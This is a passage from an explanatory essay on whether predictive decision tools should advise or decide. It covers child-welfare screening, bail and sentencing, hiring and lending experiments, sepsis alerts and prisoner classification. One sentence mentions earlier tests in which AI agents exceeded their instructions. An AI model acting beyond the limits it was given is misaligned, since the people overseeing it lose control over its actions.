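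Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 staff to find out what those grounds were. The staff judged each report as a whole and allowed for what the tool couldn't take into account. A GroupLens blog post on the study (2022), also called *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describes a worker who looked through criminal and medical records only for evidence that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with what was happening now. Out of every 100 Black children, staff overrode the rule to close reports on about 22 and to investigate about 13 others.

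Overriding a tool at random narrows any gap the tool creates, so a smaller gap in decisions is not by itself evidence of good judgment. In the first hotline example, the rule investigated 40% of northern reports and 10% of southern ones, a gap of 30 points. Suppose screeners ignore the score in half of all cases and pick a quarter of those at random. They then investigate 32.5% in the north and 17.5% in the south, which halves the gap. But with the same 250 visits, they reach about 42 of the 100 children in danger, compared with 60 under the rule.

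The evidence is poor on whether the Allegheny screeners made better decisions than the tool or just different ones. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the family again within two months, and a closed report as accurate if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the corrected records, the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. The measure is also unreliable because a child rarely enters foster care unless someone investigates first, so the screeners' decisions helped determine the outcomes used to judge them.

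#### Less discretion and a smaller gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues report findings that complicate the case for overrides. They estimate that before the tool, screeners investigated reports involving Black children about 9 to 10 points more often than reports involving white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, so differences in risk did not explain all of the original gap. The tool reduced the total gap in investigations by 3.3 points, mainly among families with the highest scores, where investigation was the default. The gap in the county's removals of children from home within three months also shrank by 1.7 points, or nearly half.

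The improvement was therefore greatest where screeners had the least freedom. A likely reason is that screeners used to close some high-scoring reports about white families that they would have investigated if the family had been Black, and the default made this harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, since investigations of top-scoring families rose for both races after the launch, slightly more sharply for white children.

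Rittenhouse and colleagues also have some evidence that the decisions got better. Judged by later removals from home, both false positive and false negative rates fell for Black and for white children. Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, so a repeat of the analysis by another team would be useful. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with the tool alone as "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people, but a county that wanted to save the cost of screeners would need that comparison.

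Taken together, the Allegheny studies suggest that the tool reduced screeners' unequal treatment of families, and that screeners' overrides limited the large increase in investigations of Black families that the scores alone would have produced. *Better Together?* found a similar pattern in its trial. Workers who had the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often, with no clear increase in harm to them, and the researchers estimated that a rule based on the score alone would have put more Hispanic and low-income families under investigation. Gaps in harm between groups also halved, but this could be due to chance, and only 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

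### Uneven overrides in court

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from American judges. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score and a recommendation. Cheng and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the judges' decisions with the tool were more racially disparate than both their decisions before they had it and the tool's own recommendations.

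According to Fogliato and colleagues, Albright identified two causes. One was that judges overrode the tool's low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. A judge who had an exaggerated belief about a group, like the hiring manager described earlier, would do the same.

The other cause requires no judge to treat anyone differently by race. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more. Suppose a tool recommends release for everyone in two counties:

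| | White defendants | Black defendants | Judges follow the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First county | 900 | 100 | 90% of the time |
| Second county | 400 | 600 | 60% of the time |

Across the two counties, judges release 81% of white defendants and 64% of Black defendants, even though every judge treats the two races alike. Release rates differed between counties before risk scores were introduced, but the differences grow when only some counties follow a lenient recommendation.

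In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia and found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more.

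Whether this leniency toward young defendants was harmful depends on the purpose of sentencing. If the only purpose is to prevent crime, the judges cancelled much of the tool's benefit. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. This is another case of omitted payoffs, and a fairness audit that scored judges against the outcome the tool predicts would count such mercy as a mistake.

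### Overseers with nothing but the profile

Researchers can vary the advice in laboratory studies, which they can't do in a working court. Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) asked people recruited online to predict defendants' risk, some of them with a tool's advice. Those with the advice still predicted less accurately than the tool alone, and couldn't reliably judge their own accuracy or the tool's. They also used the advice unevenly, and it led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

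In a second experiment, published in 2021, Green and Chen had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions on pretrial release and government loans, to test whether a score changes what people care about as well as what they believe. In the release task, the score made participants react more strongly to increases in risk, and this shift raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The effect is small and matters mostly because a more accurate prediction doesn't prevent it. *Better Together?* cautions that online experiments like these may not carry over to complicated public services.

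The European Commission's Joint Research Centre addressed one of those doubts by recruiting professionals for an experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In it, 1,400 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some saw advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The two groups were equally likely to follow the advice.

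Oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination. Participants who worked without AI made less gender-biased choices, though their choices still reflected their own biases. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

One likely reason for this failure is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Suppose an AI recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women. A recruiter who looks at one rejected woman cannot tell from her file whether she is one of the ten women the system would have recommended if they were men. The recruiter could find the pattern by comparing totals, but an overseer who approves one case at a time never sees them.

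### Why overrides help in one place and harm in another

The clearest difference between these studies is what the person knows. An Allegheny screener hears the caller and can open records that the tool has misread. A participant in an online experiment sees a profile and a number that software derived from much the same profile. Without further facts, a person can correctly override the software only by judging the same facts better, which is unlikely given the long record of comparisons between formulas and experts. Extra knowledge isn't enough, though. The judges in the mid-Atlantic study had many facts that the algorithm lacked, and most used them badly.

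Training may matter too, though none of these studies varied it. Screeners who had spent years deciding without a score could weigh it against their own judgment, while Green and Chen's participants had never done the job. Judges have long experience of bail hearings, but they get too little feedback for that experience to be much practice in forecasting.

I would expect feedback to explain a good deal, but it doesn't separate these cases. 

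Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners never learned what happened to the families they had assessed, yet these screeners coped best with wrong scores. People may not need feedback to correct a score that conflicts with a caller's account, because they can see the conflict at once, but they probably do need it to learn how much weight to give an out-of-state address.

The effect of overrides on disparity in decisions depends mostly on whether people override evenly. In the corrected Allegheny records, the tool put the "mandatory" flag on 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. If supervisors closed a fifth of the flagged reports in each group, the shares would fall to 26.0% and 16.6%, and the gap to 9.4. Even overrides narrow the gap without anyone considering race. Kentucky's judges overrode unevenly, both between counties and between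 defendants with the same rating, and the gap there grew.

Allegheny screeners work in one office, where a supervisor makes the final decision on every report. The office can investigate only so many families, so sending an investigator to one family leaves less time for others. A judge decides alone, and jailing one more defendant has little downside for the judge.

The consequences of errors also affect which mistakes people catch. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl (2012), in which officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they went along with ones that were mistakenly too low. Allegheny's screeners resisted scores that were too low much more than scores that were too high. Each group seems to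 have guarded against the error it feared more, which was an excessive sentence for the judges and an unvisited child for the screeners. The screeners therefore gave less protection to families whom the tool scored too high, and the tool's high scores went disproportionately to Black children.

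## Is advisory use the fairer default?

Organisations have to choose how to use a predictive tool before they know how well their staff will override it. They therefore need a default to follow until someone shows that another arrangement works better in their case. The computer scientist Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the default should be advisory use for now.

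His reason is that nobody has built what he calls a street-level algorithm, a single system that could deal with a person as a good caseworker does. It would remember earlier contacts, explain the rules and its own decisions, handle unforeseen situations or pass them to a human, and settle simple appeals. Until such systems exist, he thinks, fairness requires predictive tools to "focus on decision support instead".

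Narayanan makes this case in a few sentences. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. A person can know relevant facts that the tool lacks. (This is empirical.)
2. An automated rule repeats the same error in every similar case, and that is worse than the same number of scattered errors. (The first half is empirical and the second is moral.)
3. Organisations owe people a hearing, reasons and someone answerable for the result. (This is moral.)
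4. No automated system can yet provide all of this. (This is empirical, and it may stop being true.)
5. A person who receives the tool's advice does provide it. (This is empirical, and easy to overlook.)

If all five hold, advisory use is fairer than replacement. They don't show that it is fairer than using no tool at all.

### Facts without a box on the form

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe software that helped determine whether sick people could have a state-funded caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor who visited one person entered that there were none, because the person was an amputee.

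This example is slightly awkward for defenders of advisory use, because a person was present. The assessor could see what the form had missed, but she only supplied the data, and a person's knowledge is useful only if she also has some authority over the result.

Narayanan gives a similar case from Facebook. Viana Ferguson, a content moderator there, found a picture of a white family with a Black child and the caption "a home is not a home without a pet". She couldn't persuade her manager to take it down, apparently because no rule covered an insult that arose only from the picture and the caption together. A moderator who may only apply the rules can't act on such a case any more than software could.

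The designers could add a box for amputations once somebody had thought of it, but cases that nobody has thought of yet are harder. Narayanan cites Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who point out that a caseworker can rethink the policy's purpose before deciding a strange case. A trained model applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with high confidence, and can change only after someone corrects it.

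The premise is true, but it concerns only what a person can know, not how well they use it. Allegheny's screeners used what callers told them to resist scores that were wrongly low, while most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic study had extra facts and used them badly. An organisation that relies on this premise should check whether its own staff are more like the screeners or the judges.

### The same mistake many times

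Over about 20 years, British courts convicted hundreds of post office operators of theft or fraud based on evidence from faulty software. Barocas and colleagues use the scandal to show how much damage a single bug can do. The software kept accounts and made no predictions, but critics of automated decisions worry about the same kind of widespread harm from one error. The scandal also shows that people can fail to stop such errors, since prosecutors and courts made the decisions.

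Suppose that the hotline's tool has a 10% chance of misjudging all the families that have recently moved from another county, and that the hotline gets 100 such families a year. Without the tool, ten screeners would each handle ten of these families, and each screener would have an independent 10% chance of misjudging all of hers. The county should expect ten errors a year either way. But the chance of 100 errors is 10% with the tool and one in ten billion without it.

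Even if the average error is the same, scattered errors are preferable partly because they leave people a second chance. If five lenders judge an applicant independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing her, all five will do so about once in 100,000 times. If they all rely on the same faulty score, all five will wrongly refuse her one time in ten. The tool's errors also fall on people who have something in common, so a whole group can lose out together.

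There is a fairness argument for letting software decide. Barocas and colleagues also count inconsistency as an injustice, because two people with the same record may get different results depending on who opens the file, and neither can plan around that. Software removes this problem. It is also easier to correct, since a county can fix a single rule once but has to find ten screeners' mistakes one by one.

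Advisory use reduces the risk of a mass error but usually introduces other errors. For example, screeners might catch 30% of the tool's errors in a year when it is wrong about these families, but wrongly override 5% of its results when it is right.

| | Tool decides | Tool advises |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the tool is wrong about this type (10% chance) | 100 | 70 |
| Errors if the tool is right about it (90% chance) | 0 | 5 |
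| Average | 10 | 11.5 |

The county accepts slightly more errors on average to limit the size of a disaster, much as people pay for insurance to limit a large loss. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the 30%. In an office where everyone presumes the software is right, that figure could fall to almost zero, and the county would accept the extra errors and get almost no protection in return.

### What organisations owe the people they judge

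Barocas and colleagues argue that courts and agencies require officials to give reasons because officials are hard to read and prone to error, and that software that takes over an agency's work should inherit the same duties. They therefore reject the defense, sometimes made for opaque software, that human minds are opaque too. They don't extend this argument to every use of software. A hearing matters much less when a bank uses a model to spot credit card fraud, because the bank bears most of the losses from mistakes and American law generally caps the customer's share at $50.

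Evidence can't refute a moral premise like this one, but it can show which arrangements satisfy it. A defender of automation might propose holding the hearing after the decision, but that can leave most of the errors in place. Suppose the lender lets its software refuse 300 applicants, 40 of them wrongly, and offers a human review to anyone who asks. If 10% of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the others ask, the reviewer gets 17 requests. Even if she never makes a mistake, she corrects four refusals and leaves 36 wrong ones standing.

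Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the same objection in general terms. A right to review after the fact puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to use that right.

An advisory arrangement can fail this test as well. The mid-Atlantic judges' video hearings, for example, were hearings in name only. And the person available to answer for a decision may not be the one who should. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The software companies blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective, but nobody had to answer for choosing to use the software, which was arguably the worse mistake.

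### Can a system do the whole job yet?

Narayanan wrote in August 2025 that street-level algorithms were not "within close reach". AI agents have improved a great deal since then, but the tests described earlier, where agents exceeded their instructions, give little reason to put one in charge of a child-protection hotline. The premise still holds for jobs like the screener's.

For some smaller jobs, such as routine eye screening, the claim that advisory use is fairer is already false or irrelevant. An organisation therefore has to decide for each job whether the default applies.

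Narayanan adds a practical reason to prefer advisory use, which would still hold after some further progress. It is much easier to explain a prediction to a trained user than to the person it concerns. A screener can understand a list of the records behind a score, but a frightened parent may need a quite different explanation.

### Should the better predictor decide?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the New York bail study, joined the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 2018 to argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An auditor can rerun software with the defendant's race changed and everything else the same, which is impossible with a judge's decision. The auditor can also examine the data the software's makers used and the outcome they chose to predict. This works only if the law requires organisations to keep those materials and hand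 them over.

There is a serious moral case for replacing the human decision-maker wherever a tool is demonstrably better and open to audit. If software can release more defendants with no more crime, then insisting that a judge decide means jailing some people needlessly.

In the insurance example, advice produced 11.5 errors in every 100 cases and replacement produced ten. Someone who prefers advice for the sake of a hearing has to believe that giving 100 families a person who can listen to them is worth 1.5 more wrong decisions. I think many people would accept that. But if the screeners caught only 10% of the tool's errors and wrongly overrode 20% of its correct results, advice would produce 27 errors in 100 cases. A hearing would be much harder to defend with 17 extra errors, particularly to the families affected by them.

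This rival view requires a tool to be "demonstrably better", which is difficult to show. Researchers usually show that a tool predicts one recorded outcome better than people do, but that doesn't mean it decides better if people have other aims, such as mercy for the young. A tool's owners may also refuse the access that an audit needs, as in the COMPAS and SCHUFA cases. The argument for replacement seems to me to win where the predicted outcome is the only aim, auditors have access, and staff make decisions worse when they override the tool.

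### Should the institution have to prove its case first?

Green disputes the starting point of both sides. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and similar texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies ask, and Green concludes from his own review of the research that they mostly can't.

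He argues that such policies do harm as well as failing to do good, because they create a false sense of security. An agency that would never let a tool decide alone may adopt it because it expects a person to catch the tool's mistakes. His example is *Loomis*, with its rule against "determinative" scores. If a score can't change any sentence, a judge has no reason to look at it, and if it can, the court's doubts about its accuracy matter as much as before.

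Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify the tool in writing, with experiments showing that people make better decisions when they use it. Researchers would start with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then test the agency's staff. The public or an elected body would then decide whether to approve the agency's report. He suggests a city ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model. Since 2018, departments there have needed the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

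His advice on who should decide depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy tool | People decide, with the tool only if research shows that it helps | People decide without the tool |
| Trustworthy tool | Software decides most or all cases | People decide, with the tool only if research shows that it helps |

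Advisory use isn't the starting point in any of the four cells. Where Green allows it, the agency has to earn it with evidence.

His reading of the research now looks a little too pessimistic. The best trial in child protection, published after his article, found fewer injuries among children when workers had a score. Experiments on the public may also mislead agencies, because people recruited online lack the knowledge that made Allegheny's screeners useful. His test also applies only to new tools. Nobody requires a hotline to prove that its screeners treat Black and white families alike before they can continue working, so a slow approval process can protect an existing unfair practice.

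Still, he is right that the five premises can't justify buying a tool, because they compare two ways of using one. A randomised pilot, in which staff see the score for some cases and not for others, would give an agency the evidence he asks for without years of waiting. Whoever wants the tool should have to show that it helps. If the agency then adopts it, the comparison between advice and replacement becomes relevant.

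### Should anyone be predicting this at all?

The critics who go furthest say that some decisions shouldn't rest on a prediction, whoever makes the final choice. Barocas and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for cases where an organisation picks an outcome, trains a model to predict it and bases decisions on the result. They ask whether using such a system is legitimate at all, before asking how it treats different groups.

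A predictive tool can fail when the outcome it predicts doesn't match the real goal. A health system in the United States used software that predicted medical costs to find patients who would benefit from extra care. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had received less care, so the software underestimated their needs. Barocas and colleagues add that the usual account of this case may be too kind, because the real goal could have been to cut costs.

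Another problem is that many futures are hard to predict. Models of this kind typically have an area under the curve of 0.7 to 0.8. Everyone would call it cruel to separate a child from her parents because of a tool's random results. Barocas and colleagues don't give a number for how much better than random the tool has to be, and I doubt that there is one.

Narayanan calls it a "category error" to treat fairness as a statistical property of an algorithm, because what matters is the whole system that uses it. Even if journalists had found that COMPAS had equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants, it would still be an open question whether a state may lock people up for crimes they haven't committed.

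He makes a similar point about hiring. Journalists tested software that scored job applicants on video, and the same video got a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could pass an audit for bias against women and still be worthless. Calling it advisory doesn't help, because the manager learns nothing from it.

*Against Predictive Optimization*, which Narayanan wrote with Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas, extends the criticism to a whole class of decisions. Part of the problem, as Narayanan summarises it, is that a model's goals must be set in advance, while officials usually discover what they value by comparing actual policies. A college, for example, wants scholars, athletes and people who will liven up the place, but it has no agreed way to weigh them against each other, so someone has to invent one before the software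 can run.

In research on bail, Kleinberg's team found that an algorithm could choose better than judges whom to jail. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied how much risk justifies jailing someone at all. They asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. Respondents thought even short periods in jail so bad that a defendant would need to pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify detention. For example, if someone regards a month in jail as exactly as bad as being assaulted, jailing a defendant for a month to stop one assault prevents as much harm as it causes only if he was certain to commit it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such high-risk people.

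But an agency that refuses to use predictive tools still has to sort people. A hotline that can't visit every family has to guess which children are in danger, with or without a score. Older rules can be just as hard to defend. Barocas and colleagues cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of families with especially heavy rents and seldom explained why.

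An agency can sometimes avoid most of the sorting by helping more people. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, helping more people does more good than improving prediction. Suppose an agency has $1 million for grants of $1,000. Without a tool, it makes 1,000 grants, and 700 reach families in real need. If a tool costs $200,000, the agency can make only 800 grants, and even if 85% of them reach such families, only 680 families in real need get a grant.

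I find the objection to prediction strongest where the state restricts someone's freedom because of what they might do, and weaker where an office must decide whom to help first.

### What people regard as fair

Some researchers have asked people how fair an arrangement seems. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2022) reports an online experiment in which 1,598 Americans read short descriptions of decisions about police searches, school admissions and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one arrangement and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

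| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A person who sees the software's assessment and always analyses the case herself | 5.20 |
| A person without software | 4.89 |
| A person who usually relies on the software's assessment alone | 4.84 |
| Software alone | 4.64 |

This seems to favor advisory use, but the differences are small and every arrangement scored above the middle of the scale. Much of the preference for the top-rated arrangement came from a belief that it was more accurate, but the dislike of software deciding alone remained after the researchers allowed for beliefs about accuracy.

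The middle of the table is more worrying. Participants rated a person who usually goes along with the software about as highly as a person who does all the work, and the small difference could be chance. The first arrangement is close to nominal human review, yet participants hardly rated it lower, even though it was described to them honestly.

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, held the decisions constant and changed only who had supposedly made them. Their 179 participants saw the same ten loan applicants, five men and five women, with predictions from either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". Four of the men and four of the women had repaid their loans. The unbiased predictions were wrong about two of those men and two of those women, while the biased ones were right about all the men and wrong about all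 four women who had repaid.

Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst, although their predictions were identical. They rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model. The study is too small to show that these two ratings were equal, but two participants who had watched the analyst mark down every woman explicitly called the analyst fair.

People don't always prefer a human decision-maker to a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study in which students thought an algorithm was fairer than an admissions committee. In another study, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black people were underrepresented in the local force. People who expect a human to treat them badly may reasonably prefer a machine.

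Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city's search for illegal holiday lets to learn why people like having a person work with software. Participants thought a person working with software was more able and better-intentioned than software alone, and those who thought a decision-maker able and honest also tended to think the process fair. Two earlier comparisons that they cite found no significant difference between the two arrangements.

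These ratings matter because people who think a procedure is unfair are less likely to accept its results or cooperate with it. A family that expects nobody to listen may not mention a fact that would have changed the decision. But the ratings measure what people believe about procedures whose errors they mostly can't see. Trials can test whether a person with a tool really is more able, and the pooled results described earlier were disappointing. An organisation that treated high ratings as proof of fairness could try to raise them by putting a person's name at the bottom of every letter, without making its decisions any fairer.

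### Approvals by software, refusals by people

A popular compromise is to automate favorable decisions and leave refusals to a human. The lender could grant the 700 loans that its software approves and have the officer read the other 300 files. At 20 minutes a file, that saves 233 hours a week over reading all 1,000. Colorado's law similarly lets a person ask for human review only after a decision has gone against her.

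The rule mainly protects people whom the tool underrates. Suppose 500 applicants belong to group A and 500 to group B, and the software approves 400 in A and 300 in B. The table shows the disparity in approval decisions.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Officer approves 20% of the refused files in each group | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
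| Officer approves 30% of them in A and 10% in B | 86% | 64% | 22 points |

The officer's review can only raise approvals in both groups, so no applicant is worse off than with the software alone. But the gap between the groups can still widen if she treats their files differently. More of group B's applicants also have to wait, because 40% of them go to the officer, compared with 20% of group A's. And the officer knows that the software marked every file she sees for refusal, so her review is not independent of its recommendation.

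It isn't always obvious which decision is the favourable one. Closing a hotline report helps a parent who has done nothing wrong but can leave a child in danger. Releasing a defendant is favourable to him, though perhaps not to the person he is accused of threatening. A loan can ruin someone who can't repay it. Utah's chatbot follows the asymmetric rule almost exactly, since it renews prescriptions and passes other requests to a doctor. But the reviewing doctors wanted more information before some of the renewals it recommended, and a patient can be pleased with a renewal that isn't safe.

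Automatic approval also attracts people who want to cheat. Barocas and colleagues note that when a model relies on things that are easy to change, people can improve their scores without changing the outcome the score stands for. If approval is automatic, an applicant who learns which answers work is approved without review by anyone who might notice.

The rule fails when places are scarce, because each acceptance takes a place that someone else needed. Suppose 1,000 households apply for 100 flats. Software gives 60 flats to the households with the highest scores, and caseworkers read the other 940 files to fill the remaining 40. If the caseworkers had read all 1,000 files, they would have ranked 45 of the software's 60 households and 55 of the other 940 among the 100 neediest. But they have only 40 flats left, so they must refuse 15 of those 55. Those 15 households lose out to households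 that the software accepted and the caseworkers would have ranked lower, even though a person formally made every refusal.

An agency with scarce places could let the software decide only the clearest cases and hold back enough places for everyone whose records might be misleading. But to know how many places to hold back, the agency would have to read in full a random sample of all the files, including those the software accepted.

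### When the default holds, weakens or reverses

The case for advisory use is strongest in jobs like the hotline screener's, where a wrong decision can do terrible harm and many of the facts come in by telephone and never reach the database. There is also some evidence that the staff use those facts well.

The case for advisory use weakens as the time for each decision shrinks. A screener with 20 minutes can listen, look through the records and disagree with the score, but one with two minutes will probably follow it, and the family gets no more of a hearing than it would from software. A county with this problem can pay for more screeners, or it can admit that the tool decides and then test the threshold, publish the error rates and provide a proper appeal. Uneven overrides also weaken the case. If a court finds that its judges are harsher than the tool mainly with Black defendants, as Albright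 found in Kentucky, it also has to fix how they use their discretion.

Replacing the human decision-maker with software is the better starting point when the records contain nearly everything that matters to the decision, someone independent has measured the errors for each group at the threshold in use, and mistakes are easy to correct. Eye screening comes close to meeting these conditions, though patients whom the software wrongly sends home go a year without being checked. The case for replacement is also stronger when the alternative to software is no decision at all.

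Sometimes a tool should neither advise nor decide. The outcome in its data may be a poor measure of what matters, its predictions may be barely more accurate than guessing, or the decision may be wrong even with a perfect forecast. If a score rises when there is a bookshelf in the background of a job candidate's video, a manager who uses it will choose worse than if she had never seen it, and an employer that expects her to ignore it has no reason to buy the software.

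## How can a tool's role be stated and kept true in practice?

Once an organisation has chosen a role for its tool, it has to write the role down, design the work around it, and later check whether staff have kept to it. It can start with an intended-use statement that covers what the tool is for, who uses it, who makes the decision, and what happens when a person's judgement differs from the tool's output.

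### A statement for a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and doctors try to treat it within hours. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 adults a month and 120 of them develop sepsis. Every hour, software uses vital signs, blood tests and drug records to estimate each patient's chance of having sepsis, and it alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a threshold. In a month it flags 200 patients, 80 with sepsis and 120 without, and misses the other 40 who have it.

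The hospital's statement could fit on one page:

| Question | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| What decision is the alert for? | Whether to start sepsis treatment for an adult on a general ward. Staff do not use it for children, in intensive care, or to decide who gets a bed. |
| Who sees it? | The patient's nurse, who calls the ward doctor. |
| Who decides? | The ward doctor. The software orders no tests or drugs. |
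| With what time and information? | Fifteen minutes at the bedside, with the full record and the readings that raised the estimate. |
| What if the doctor disagrees with the alert? | She picks a reason from a short list and sets a time within two hours to look again. A nurse who is still worried calls the senior doctor. Managers do not count disagreements against anyone. |
| What does it mean if there is no alert? | Nothing. The software misses one in three patients with sepsis, so nurses keep checking everyone as before. |
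| What does the patient hear? | That software prompted the check, which doctor made the decision, and how to ask for a second opinion. |

Anyone can check these answers against what happens on the ward. For example, 200 alerts a month at 15 minutes each take 50 hours of doctors' time. If the hospital hasn't set aside those hours, its answer about time is false.

The row about patients without an alert is easy to leave out. If a nurse takes the lack of an alert as an all-clear and checks those patients less often, the software has in effect made the decision for 1,800 people, including the 40 whose sepsis it missed.

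The figures behind the statement have to come from the hospital's own patients. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn that buyers often can't rely on a vendor's accuracy figures, because the vendor usually developed the model on a different population. Their example is the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers checked it, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. At those rates, the invented hospital would get 360 alerts a month, about 40 of them correct, and the alerts would take 90 hours of doctors' time.

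### Sorting tools into classes

Some organisations have tried to standardise roles by sorting tools into classes. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, distinguishes clinical tools that extend what a person can perceive, as a microscope does, from tools that take over part of the work and leave the person to monitor the result. The sepsis software does both. It plots a patient's temperature and pulse, which helps the doctor see a pattern, and it checks 2,000 patients every hour, which no nurse would have time to do.

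The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes American doctors use, sorts medical software into three classes. Assistive software detects something relevant, such as a spot on a scan, without analysing it. Augmentative software analyses or measures data and gives the doctor a clinically meaningful output. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor taking part at that moment. The autonomous class has three levels, which depend on whether a doctor has to act to carry out the conclusion, gets a chance to override it, or has to step in to contest it.

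A sepsis alert that shows a 30% risk would be augmentative. If the screen said "Sepsis: start antibiotics", the software would be closer to the lowest autonomous level, even though a doctor still had to order the drugs. So a tool that is advisory in the sense used here can count as autonomous in the Association's scheme, because the classes describe the software's share of the work. They don't cover conditions on the ward, so a hospital could correctly call its alert augmentative even if doctors had two minutes per patient and approved every alert.

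RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) finds that people often discuss and govern criminal justice tools as one category, even though the tools differ widely in intended use and influence on human judgment. A task force at the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, wrote the *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), which gives police, courts, prisons and community organisations a procedure for telling these tools apart.

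An agency first answers six screening questions, one of which is whether the system makes autonomous decisions about liberty "without the possibility of substantial human review". If any answer is yes and the agency can't fix the problem, it should not use the system. Otherwise it rates the system's risk and likely benefit as low or substantial. A tool that influences bail, sentencing or parole counts as substantial risk whether it advises or decides, so an agency can't lower the rating by calling the tool advisory. The Council deliberately set the bar for "substantial" low, at about 4 on a scale of 10.

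The screening question about liberty is weak by itself, because review remains possible even when a reviewer approves everything. The Council's definition of meaningful human oversight is much stricter. It requires reviewers to have access to information, enough time, training and the authority to override the tool, and it requires documentation and accountability from the agency.

#### Classifying prisoners

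In September 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice published *Critical Case Studies*, three worked examples with hypothetical uses. They cover software that drafts police reports, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and tools that classify prisoners. The Council explains that the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose, and how much capacity the agency has for oversight.

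Michigan has a system of the third kind. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence* reports that a pilot was due to start on 1 December 2026, using software that estimates how likely a prisoner is to be violent. The prisons have four security levels, which affect how freely prisoners can move and which programmes they get. Under the framework's questions, this is a substantial-risk tool because it affects access to programmes. The Council would therefore want independent validation, a pilot of at least six months, a full reassessment every year, and a record of every override and the reason for it.

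FOX 2 Detroit reports that the security level is based on the software's determination. According to bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*, a Ukrainian report relaying the American site Futurism, it isn't known whether the software will set the level or only recommend one. The department also hasn't explained how it calculated its claim that predictions of violence will improve by 30%.

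An intended-use statement would settle the first point, but it would have to account for the pace of the work. Michigan's software will assess prisoners in real time, whereas staff used to assess them on a schedule. Suppose a prison holds 1,000 people and reviews each of them once a year, or about four each working day. If the software proposes a new level for 1% of them each day, staff will have ten proposals to review, seven days a week. Officers who had time for four proper reviews will probably start approving the proposals unread.

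### Designs that keep advice advisory

The way the software presents its advice can make it easier or harder for staff to exercise the judgment that the statement gives them.

#### Recording a judgment first

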